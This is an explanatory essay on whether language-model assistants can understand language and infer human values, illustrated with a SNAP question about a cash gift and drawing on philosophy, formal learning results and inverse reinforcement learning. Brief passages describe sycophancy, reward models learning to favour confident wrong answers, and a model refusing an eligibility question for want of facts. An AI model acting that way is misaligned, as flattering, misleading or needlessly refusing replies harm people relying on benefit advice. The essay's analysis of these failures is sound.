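# Can AI systems understand language and model human values well enough to serve the public?

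## What the question asks, and how today's assistants are built

Today's AI assistants are built around language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. People use these assistants to answer questions, draft documents and carry out tasks. Governments have begun to use them too, for translation, summaries and chatbots that answer questions about an agency's rules, as Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues note in *LLMs in social services* (2026). Whether such systems can serve the public depends partly on whether they can understand what people tell them, whether they can form a usable picture of what people care about, and whether they use these abilities if they have them.

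### A question about a cash gift

A woman who receives help from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food benefit once known as food stamps, might ask the chatbot on her state's website, "My brother gave me cash, does that change my food stamps?" This is an ordinary question. Ben Molin, describing the chatbot of the benefits website SNAP Screener in July 2026, lists "Does ______ count as income?" among the questions it should handle. Four things have to go right for the woman to get good service.

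The system has to understand the words. "Food stamps" is an old name for SNAP, which is called CalFresh in California. "Change" covers both the size of her benefit and her duty to report the money. "Gave" suggests that her brother does not expect the money back.

It also has to work out what she needs and what she left out, which here is a good deal. The federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 273.9 Income and deductions*, counts any direct payment of money that is a gain or benefit as income, so cash from a brother normally counts. Loans don't count, and neither does rent that a relative pays straight to the landlord out of his own pocket, or irregular income of up to $30 in a quarter. One-off lump sums are also not counted as income, but the regulation's examples are payments such as tax refunds and insurance settlements, and don't include gifts.

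The states set the remaining rules. In Georgia, a cash gift counts as income but a gift card does not, and a loan needs a written agreement with both signatures, according to Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' *3420 Income* (2026). Arizona Department of Economic Security's *Gifts and Contributions*, last revised in October 2023, treats one-off cash gifts as income once they pass $30 in a calendar quarter, but exempts a cash "contribution" from a relative up to $300 a quarter. Whether $100 from a brother counts as income therefore seems to depend on whether it is classed as a gift or a contribution.

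So a useful reply probably begins by asking how much it was, whether he will do it again next month, and which state she lives in. The benefits company Propel points out in *Building a SNAP LLM eval* that a model could take an eligibility question so literally that it refused to answer because the person had not supplied every relevant fact, which would be accurate but useless. Propel also gives the example of a person two months out of work with $10,000 in the bank, who is ineligible in Texas but can be eligible in California.

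Next, the system needs a fair picture of what she and the public value. She presumably wants to keep buying groceries and avoid a demand for repayment next year. She may also want to keep her brother's finances out of it. The public wants aid to go to the people entitled to it, under rules that treat everyone alike. These aims can conflict. If her brother paid her landlord directly, the money would not count, and a friend who knew the rules would surely mention it, but some taxpayers would call that coaching. Understanding English and the regulation does not settle what an agency's chatbot should do here.

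Finally, the system has to act on that picture. It might represent her situation and interests correctly and still send her a reply that doesn't reflect them, for instance because its training rewarded replies that please the user (researchers call this sycophancy).

The fixes also differ, because a system that misreads "food stamps" needs to understand language better, while one that never asks which state she lives in may already understand it very well.

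### How developers build an assistant

Most of a model's knowledge of language comes from pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and start with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

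L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the parameters. The formula has no term for meaning, truth or values. But a network predicts the next word of a benefits manual better if it has learned grammar, and better still if it has also learned something about benefits. Some famous thought experiments are about whether this kind of skill could ever amount to understanding.

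Models can also learn about values at this stage, since people's writing is full of praise, blame, advice and quarrels, and a model must anticipate all of it to predict text well. Because the model learns from what people wrote, people who write little have little influence on it. Developers also shape the training text by favouring sources such as Wikipedia and books and by filtering out hateful text. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that automatic filters can also remove legitimate writing in African American English. Such filtering is in effect a decision about whose words count, made before anyone rates the model's answers.

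A freshly pretrained model continues text. Given the woman's question, it might well produce a second question, as if the first came from a web forum. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on human feedback. Usually, people compare two or more answers to the same request and choose the best. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices and scores each answer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In another variant, a stronger AI model makes the comparisons, because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

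Human feedback teaches a model something about how people use language, such as that a question calls for an answer. It is also the most direct way people's values reach the model, but it is limited. A rater records only which answer looked better at the time, and the rater is not the woman with the cash gift. If a confident wrong answer about SNAP looks better to raters than a hedged right one, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher.

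Some developers also publish a long description of how they want their models to behave, and use it in training. Anthropic has one for its model, Claude, and describes it as a crucial part of training (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the model critiques and revises its own responses against the principles, so training does not rely on human feedback alone. Enterprise AI World reports that Claude also uses the document to create artificial training data (*Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*).

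*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith, et al.) asks the model to attend to five things in a request: the person's immediate desires, their final goals, the unstated standards a response should meet, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their wellbeing. Most of this applies easily to the woman's message. Her immediate desire is a yes or a no. Her final goal is to keep her benefits without getting into trouble, and an unstated standard is that the answer should apply in her state. The document also asks the model to seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but treats needless questions on simple tasks as a fault.

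OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it intends chiefly for human readers; Askell and Carlsmith address theirs to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for specific rules partly because an assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. It also argues that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values. A more capable model might work out Arizona's rule on gifts unaided, but it could not discover by reasoning how much weight Arizonans want to give to privacy. The company still makes that choice, but writing it down at least lets outsiders object to it.

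An AI model may not follow the principles written for it, and OpenAI lists several reasons why. Training may lag behind the principles or teach the model something inconsistent with them. In real use, the model also encounters situations that its training did not cover. Finally, a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then go wrong in a new setting.

For public services, developers usually also add retrieval, which looks up documents before the model answers. The model needs current documents because its parameters stay fixed after training, while SNAP's income limits, for example, change every October. Software turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another, and compares it with the embeddings of stored passages. It then gives the model the question and the closest passages.

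*PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant of this sort for behavioural health organisations. The language model GPT-4 identifies a person's needs from their background and goals, and a retrieval system matches those needs against more than 1,300 resources that support workers have vetted. For benefits, GPT-4 only picks out facts such as age, monthly income and savings, and fixed formulas work out eligibility, because the model's own answer could be wrong or out of date. The assistant also suggests follow-up questions for the support worker to ask.

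Retrieval supplies current facts, but the documents it draws on can also reflect values. A state's policy manual and a legal aid group's guide may cover the same rule but differ on whether to mention the landlord. Retrieval also can't supply what the woman left out. *Public Benefits Bench*, Vals AI's test of models on SNAP questions, distinguishes web search, which can fill gaps in what the model learned and find rules that have changed since, from conversation, which brings out the facts of the case.

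### Values, preferences and reliability

A preference is a ranking of options, which a person may state or reveal by choosing. A value is something the person cares about and would stand by on reflection. After a long day, the woman might prefer to read that she need not report the money. If she would be dismayed to learn later that the answer was false, her preference for it was a poor guide to what she values. Askell and Carlsmith similarly accept dependence on an assistant where the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

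Van Duijn and colleagues instead use "preference alignment" for subjective matters that vary from person to person, such as writing style, and "value alignment" for broad principles such as fairness and honesty. That division is useful for engineers, but the test of reflection matters more here, because training on human feedback collects rankings without recording whether the raters would stand by them on reflection.

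The answer also depends on whether the question is about what a model can do at its best or what it does every time. Assistants usually pick each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature. Gosciak and colleagues illustrate this with the cash gift. Chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT models will generally answer correctly that the money counts as income, even when the wording or temperature changes slightly, but they can still reply that cash gifts don't need to be reported.

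One correct answer shows that an assistant can do a task. Reliability is harder to achieve, because it means doing the task correctly across repeated tries and small changes of wording. Suppose an assistant answers 95 percent of questions correctly and its errors fall at random. An agency using it to answer 10,000 questions a month would send out about 500 wrong answers, and a person who needed ten correct answers in a row would have about a 60 percent chance of getting them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

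### What counts as well enough

Whether that is acceptable depends first on the task and how much harm an error could do, so no single accuracy figure can settle it. A clumsy summary of office opening hours does little harm. But if the woman fails to report money that counts, she may later face a demand for repayment, and if she wrongly believes that her brother's help disqualifies her, she may give up food she is entitled to. Askell and Carlsmith, who mostly favour judgement over rules, think clear rules make more sense where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. The fixed formulas in *PeerCoPilot* are consistent with that view.

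It also depends on who can catch the error. Gosciak and colleagues study caseworkers at nonprofit organisations, partly because a trained professional can stop a wrong answer before it reaches a client. The woman alone with her phone has no professional to do this. Even for caseworkers, Gosciak and colleagues suggest that perhaps a chatbot should not be used at all for the most consequential questions, such as those on eligibility.

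An assistant's value also depends on what people would use instead. Vals AI notes that phone waits at state offices routinely exceed an hour, and that people who cannot get through are likely to ask a general-purpose chatbot. An imperfect official assistant might be better than the wait or the chatbot, but worse than a good caseworker who is free to talk.

Different kinds of evidence are relevant to different parts of this standard. Philosophical and mathematical arguments can establish what follows from a set of assumptions, for example that a certain kind of data could never be enough to answer a certain question, but they cannot establish how often a particular chatbot gets Georgia's rules wrong.

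Tests of models alone can show what an answer depends on, because researchers can put the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions, to many models and change one detail at a time. But these tests measure only the models' answers, and Gosciak and colleagues caution that automated benchmarks may bear little resemblance to real work.

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which people get the assistant, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the assistant if it is too large to be luck. People may ignore a right answer or follow a wrong one, and only a study that includes them will show this. These trials are somewhat artificial, however. In Gosciak and colleagues' trial, the researchers prepared the chatbot's suggestions in advance, and they measured whether caseworkers answered correctly, not whether households received their benefits.

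Pilots and audits of public services come closest to testing the situation of the woman at her state's website. An auditor can put her question to the live chatbot and check the reply against the manual, and the people running a pilot can record what real users ask and where they give up. Pilots and audits usually lack a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. The records may also not show wrong answers that nobody noticed.

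## Arguments about whether text alone can give understanding

Long before language models existed, philosophers used thought experiments to argue about whether a system that only handles symbols could understand what the symbols mean. Those thought experiments now apply to working machines, because a language model receives only text during pretraining.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) tries to refute "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He receives more Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the new characters to the old. He follows such rules to answer written questions so well that people outside take him for a native speaker.

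The man in Searle's Chinese room does everything a computer would do in running the program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle infers that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. He concludes that anything that did understand would need causal powers equal to those of the brain, and that a better program would not supply them.

Searle's argument depends on inferring that the room as a whole doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. Critics answer that he is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and would still understand nothing. But nobody has met a person who has memorised millions of such rules, so intuitions about him may be unreliable. It is also normal to ask whether a whole understands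 something. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, give the example of asking whether the scientific community understands consciousness. The critics have shown that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands Chinese, though they haven't shown that it does.

Searle's argument also gives no reason to expect a machine to make mistakes, because he stipulates that the room's answers are good.

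### The dictionary and the octopus

Searle's conclusion applies to every program, including one that controls a robot with cameras. The symbol grounding problem, posed by Stevan Harnad in 1990, is more specific to systems that receive only symbols. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates it with a dictionary. Someone who knows no English looks up "cash" and finds "money", then looks up "money" and finds "coins and banknotes", and continues in a loop of words without ever reaching an actual banknote. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, though its loop is much larger.

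Harnad's argument depends on the premise that no number of links between symbols can link a symbol to a thing. The best reply is that a dictionary is a poor stand-in for the training text. The people who wrote that text had handled banknotes and argued with landlords, and what they wrote depended on their experiences. The text therefore carries information about the world, much as a thermometer reading carries information about a room to someone who has never entered it.

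In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that the text carries this information but deny that it grounds the model's words. In their view, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", which is different from learning that Paris is the capital of France. They conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem by relying on people who have already solved it.

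Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

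Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Training data contain only the expressions, which they call form. They conclude that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) quote and dispute this passage in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. The key premise of Bender and Koller's argument is that form alone carries too little information for anyone to work out the meaning.

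Several linguists and computer scientists counter that people write for reasons. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. After "I have two cats", hardly anyone continues with "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a natural continuation. A system that predicts such continuations well has to somehow distinguish these cases, which differ in their meaning.

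The bear example is also a weaker objection than it was in 2020. An octopus that had tapped a million cables would have read plenty of advice about bears, and language models now produce text and solve problems that appear nowhere in their training data. Even in 2021, Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that scepticism about future models might be premature, though they did not find it obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding.

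The octopus example does illustrate a useful distinction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates linguistic meaning, which an expression has in any context, from speaker meaning, which is what somebody intends to communicate by it on a given occasion. The woman who asks whether her brother's cash changes her food stamps may mean to ask whether she is in trouble. Text is a good source for linguistic meaning, but an AI system often needs to know something about her to work out what she means, as would a human stranger reading her message.

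### What gives a word its meaning

Much of the disagreement comes from different theories of meaning. On one theory, words have meaning because they refer to things in the world. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a speaker can refer to a thing without having had any contact with it. People who know almost nothing about Napoleon can refer to him today because their use of his name goes back, through other speakers, to whoever gave it to him. As Millière and Buckner report, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as a member of the linguistic community.

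Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Koch suggests that the model's design can take the place of this intention, since developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement.

A related view treats models as a cultural technology, whose output is meaningful only because it derives from what people wrote. Lederman and Mahowald discuss this view. Similarly, a photocopy of a benefits letter keeps the letter's meaning even though the photocopier understands nothing. But models can apparently introduce new names, for instance for the parts of a picture they have just drawn with text characters, and these names have no earlier use from which to borrow meaning. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model may have the intentions needed to introduce a name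 if ascribing them to it best explains its behaviour. This response is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison with a photocopier.

Piantadosi and Hill start from a different theory, in which a concept's meaning is its role in a network of inferences. They note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful even though it is hard to point to what either refers to. Text contains plenty of evidence about these inferential roles. The theory suits the language of benefits fairly well. For example, Georgia does not count a gift card as income, and nobody could learn that by inspecting the card.

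One objection is that if meaning depends on the whole network, changing any part could change the meaning of everything else. Millière and Buckner point out that Ned Block, who developed the theory, also required the network to connect perception with action. Floridi and colleagues add that people's concepts have the roles they do partly because of sense experience and the practice of giving reasons. The last two objections seem stronger for a word like "hungry" than for a term like "countable income".

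According to a third theory, a system's internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state has the function of carrying it. The last condition is needed to explain mistakes. A frog's brain state that responds to flies will sometimes respond to a bee, and this counts as an error only because evolution selected the state for catching flies.

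Mollo and Millière apply this theory to what they call the vector grounding problem, named after the vectors, or lists of numbers, that models compute with. Training a model to predict the next word selects mainly for internal states that track text. But they argue that training on human feedback can favour states that help make answers factually accurate, and so give those states the function of representing the world. If they are right, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

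But if raters reward answers that only sound accurate, training may select for states that track what raters find convincing. By the same theory, a confident false answer about SNAP would then not be a malfunction. Floridi and colleagues object that any such tracking still depends on the grounding that people put into the text.

### What mathematicians can prove about learning from text

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) replaces the octopus with a formal problem. A learner is given an unknown formal language and can check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. These checks resemble those that programmers write into their code, and they give the learner more help than ordinary text would. From the results, the learner must construct representations of the expressions that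 show whether any two are equal in any context.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target, and represents the target by the position of the first match. In a language of sums, "2+2" and "4" get the same representation.

If an expression's value can change with context, the learner can fail. Consider a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number M. A program checks whether a visible number n is smaller than M, and the learner must find out whether this check always means the same as "True". Suppose the learner asks about every n up to a million and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, in which case the two expressions always agree, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case they differ at the next n. No finite number of questions can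 rule out a difference at some larger n.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because it requires mastery without a single error over numbers of unlimited size. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can halve the range with each question and find M in about twenty questions. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. The theorem also applies to any learner restricted to such questions, including a human. But it does describe a real difficulty, since the right answer to the woman's question depends on her state, which her words don't reveal.

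The more hopeful results concern entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen begin with speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe to be true. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

that is, when a speaker is as likely to say x and then y as to say x twice. If x entails y, then y is available whenever x is. If it doesn't, there is some situation in which x is true and y false, and there the speaker would repeat x but never add y.

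Real people don't talk like this, so the three researchers also consider speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it. They call them Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. The test becomes

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. Roughly, x entails y if saying y after x is as redundant as saying y twice. So the probabilities of texts contain the entailments, provided that the speakers are Gricean and the model has learned the probabilities perfectly. Merely counting sentences would not be practical. For four-word sentences it would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on, and for ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A model would have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen.

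Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. It detected entailment well above chance, and on the broad collections it worked better for models that were better at predicting text. But the result was the reverse of what the theory predicts, because entailed sentences were more likely to come next, whereas speakers in the theory should avoid them. This is probably because people repeat themselves, sum up and draw conclusions. In books, news and reviews, between about 0.2 and 1.9 percent of the sentences checked were entailed by the five before them, far more than Gricean speakers would produce. For sentences with "and" and "or", the original version of the test worked better than the reversed one.

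The assumption about speakers was therefore wrong, but the models had still learned something about entailment from text. This is evidence against Bender and Koller's claim that form carries no usable information about meaning. It doesn't show that a model's words refer to anything, since entailment is a relation between sentences.

### An objection from linguistics

Some linguists reject any comparison between language models and human language. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning, while models analyse flat strings of words, and that models need enormous amounts of input where children need little. They also contrast the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that one data centre needs to run 100,000 chips,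 but this compares a whole data centre with a single brain, and energy use has no clear bearing on understanding.

The best evidence from Bolhuis and colleagues concerns "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on the position of words in a sequence rather than on grammatical structure. Brain imaging suggests that people process such rules differently from those of real languages. In two recent studies they cite, models learned English written backwards about as well as normal English. An earlier study had found that models learn real English better than impossible variants, but Bolhuis and colleagues object that its clearest case was randomly shuffled words, which are not a language.

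Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, replies that using language is what counts. He notes that his five-year-old speaks very competently but can't draw a syntax tree. There is also good evidence that models are sensitive to hierarchical structure. Millière and Buckner describe how models continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. But they grant that models' success doesn't refute the argument that children must have innate grammatical constraints, because models are trained on vastly more words than any child encounters.

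Both sides may be right, because a system that learns backwards English as easily as normal English is probably a poor model of a child but could still read a benefits manual. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (Leivada, Dentella and Murphy, 2023) likewise criticizes models as scientific theories, because they "hardly offer any explanations for language".

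### Shallow and deep understanding

Understanding also comes in degrees. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues propose in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (2026) that the brain's language system achieves only shallow understanding. It recognises words and works out how they combine, but it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog. They argue that deep understanding requires it to pass information to other systems, which build models of the minds, objects and places that a sentence describes.

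The evidence is strongest for thinking about other people's beliefs, where a specific brain region responds to both stories and silent films. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for most other brain systems is still thin. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour. Casto and colleagues regard early models such as GPT-2 as clear cases of shallow understanding. Larger models may develop separate mechanisms for language and for other kinds of thinking, even if they are trained only on text.

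A system that read the cash gift question shallowly would recognise that a brother gave money and that the question is about SNAP. With a deeper reading, it would also consider the household's income, whether the payment will come again next month, and the person's possible fear of losing her grocery money.

Chen and colleagues compare two ways of predicting how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores past measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION applies Newton's formula, ignores air resistance and gets 76 percent. LOOK-UP understands more if understanding is measured by performance on this test, but EQUATION understands more if it depends on what the system contains, because EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. EQUATION also handles new cases better, since LOOK-UP has no entry for a time nobody measured. Some accounts of understanding add other requirements, such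 as the right history of contact with the subject, or conscious experience.

Chen and colleagues don't choose between these accounts, but they recommend that anyone who makes a claim about understanding specify the system, what it supposedly understands and which account they are using. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because a model was trained to predict words, predicting words is all it can do. The training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does, so researchers have to examine the system itself.

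### What an agency can leave open

A state agency choosing a chatbot doesn't need to settle most of these arguments. If two chatbots would give the same answers to every question, it makes no difference to the woman's groceries whether the meaning of their words is borrowed or their own, or whether they learned language as children do. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance probably matters most for AI systems that serve as tools. History and experience may matter more for companions or therapists, so an agency would find it harder to choose a chatbot to comfort the bereaved.

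The difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION matters because it affects how far an agency can trust a test. If a chatbot has only stored answers to familiar questions, a good score on 500 questions is weak evidence that it will answer correctly for an unusual household. An agency could still use it safely, but only for the questions it covers. It also matters whether training on human feedback selected for accurate answers or for convincing ones.

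Floridi and colleagues offer a precise way to state the problem of missing context. They call an answer sound if a well-informed person could have drawn every claim in it from reliable sources, given the user's situation. When people in different situations might send the same message, a safe answer asserts only what holds for all of them. In response to the question about the brother's cash, the chatbot can safely assert very little until it has asked for the missing facts.

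Floridi and colleagues also hold that understanding a claim involves being answerable for it, which they think a language model cannot be. An agency doesn't need to settle that dispute either, because somebody has to be responsible for what the chatbot says in any case. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares.

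## What a person's behaviour can and cannot reveal about their values

An assistant that understood every word about the brother's cash would still need some idea of what the woman cares about. She has probably never written that down, and nobody is likely to ask her. Developers therefore often rely on what people do, such as which of two answers a rater picks or how long a user watches a video. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". Computer scientists have studied how much such choices can reveal about values, and several of their results are discouraging.

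### Many goals fit the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The computer then looks for a policy, a rule for what the agent does in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer starts with the policy and tries to work out the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour by an optimal agent.

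The simplest reward function that fits a person's behaviour is zero everywhere. Every action then earns the same reward, so any behaviour is optimal and zero is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general condition. In a known environment, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

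(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The condition holds when switching to action a for one step never increases that total. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so the condition holds for any policy.

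Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what the agent wants. An observer can also rule out the zero reward by assuming that people want something.

Different values can produce the same behaviour. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, but if another square, y, lies on a shortest path, it may value y too, though less. Both explanations fit every step it takes. Similarly, a woman who reports her income every month may care about honesty or fear a demand for repayment, and her reports look the same either way.

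Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a real person's goals may not have this property. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They offer a way to identify it for agents whose choices contain a certain kind of randomness. Randomness can help because it can show how strong a preference is. A perfect chooser who slightly prefers tea to coffee takes tea every time, just like one who hates coffee, while an imperfect chooser with the same slight preference sometimes takes coffee.

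### Choices with some noise in them

The usual model of an imperfect chooser makes the probability of an option c rise with its value U(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

If the outcome is uncertain, U(c) is the expected value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this choice model as the most common one in machine learning and AI alignment. β measures how reliably the person chooses what is better for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers have extended the model to direct comparisons between options, so it also underlies much of the human-feedback training used for today's assistants.

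Suppose raters see two replies to the question about the brother's cash. Reply A is a confident "no", and reply B asks which state the woman lives in. The raters pick A 73 percent of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Under the model, the log-odds equal β times the difference in value, so

β · [U(A) − U(B)] ≈ 1

If raters choose reply A over reply B 73 percent of the time, a logistic model of choice implies that β times the gap in value between A and B is about 1, where β measures how reliably raters choose the reply they value more. If β is 1, A is better than B by 1. If β is 2, the raters choose more reliably and the gap is only 0.5. If β is −1, the raters tend to choose the reply that is worse by their own values, and the gap is −1, so B is better. A million more comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 73 percent, but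 they would not separate β from the gap.

If β were positive and the same for every choice, the problem would disappear, because β would only set the units. But people take more care over some choices than others. Someone might pick one flat over another 73 percent of the time with β = 2, and one chatbot reply over another 73 percent of the time with β = 0.5, because she barely reads the replies. The difference in value to her is then 0.5 between the flats and 2 between the replies. A system that assumed one β for everything would wrongly conclude that both choices matter to her equally.

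A negative β can describe a narrow class of choices quite well, such as those of raters who fall for confident wrong answers about SNAP. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also stress that human errors are often systematic. For instance, people react to how a choice is framed and misjudge high and low probabilities. Unlike random slips, these errors do not average out over many observations, so they look like preferences.

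### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person's preferences without any assumption about how rational the person is. They suppose that the observer knows the person's whole policy and can already predict every action perfectly. The observer only has to explain the policy by splitting it into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The pair is a possible explanation if p(R) equals the policy.

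It follows almost at once that any reward function can fit, since there is always some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. One such explanation turns the person's goals upside down. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A rational person who wants R and an "anti-rational" person who wants the opposite, and always plans badly, behave identically in every situation.

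Suppose a woman on benefits throws away a letter asking her to report changes in her income. Perhaps she wants to keep her benefits and mistook the letter for advertising. Perhaps she doesn't care about the benefits. Or perhaps she wants to lose them and is generally so bad at getting what she wants that she has kept them for years. Her behaviour is consistent with all three explanations, though nearly everyone would dismiss the last.

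When several explanations fit the facts, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing (p, R) to (−p, −R) adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the two are about equally simple.

Some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are probably simpler than the true one. An observer can assume a reward of zero and a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed policy. Or the observer can assume that the person gets one point for each thing they do, and always takes the action that earns the most points at that moment. Every explanation has to reproduce the policy, and these two contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation must also specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits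 of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many facts like this.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. An explanation's simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. But the reversal of goals is the more worrying result, and it does not depend on the conjecture.

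A system needs to know which explanation of a person's behaviour is correct when it tries to help them do better than they would alone. It doesn't need to know this just to predict or imitate them, because all the explanations predict the same actions. For example, a reminder about the letter helps someone who threw it away by mistake but annoys someone who meant to. Without assumptions about how rational the person is, the system cannot rule out that acting on its best guess about their values will turn out at least half as badly as the worst it could do.

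People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is alone. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a system learning what people value, but somebody has to supply the assumptions.

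### Wrong models of how people choose

Any assumptions about how preferences produce behaviour will be partly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that the relationship is too complex for any realistic model to capture fully. They ask whether a mostly right model at least yields a mostly right reward function. They warn that if a slight error in the model could cause a large error in the reward, the problem might be impossible to overcome in practice.

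*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulated people to test how well values can be inferred from behaviour. Nobody knows real people's true reward functions, so the researchers could not have checked their inferences about them. The simulated people had various defects, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner watched each of them act in small artificial worlds and estimated what they wanted.

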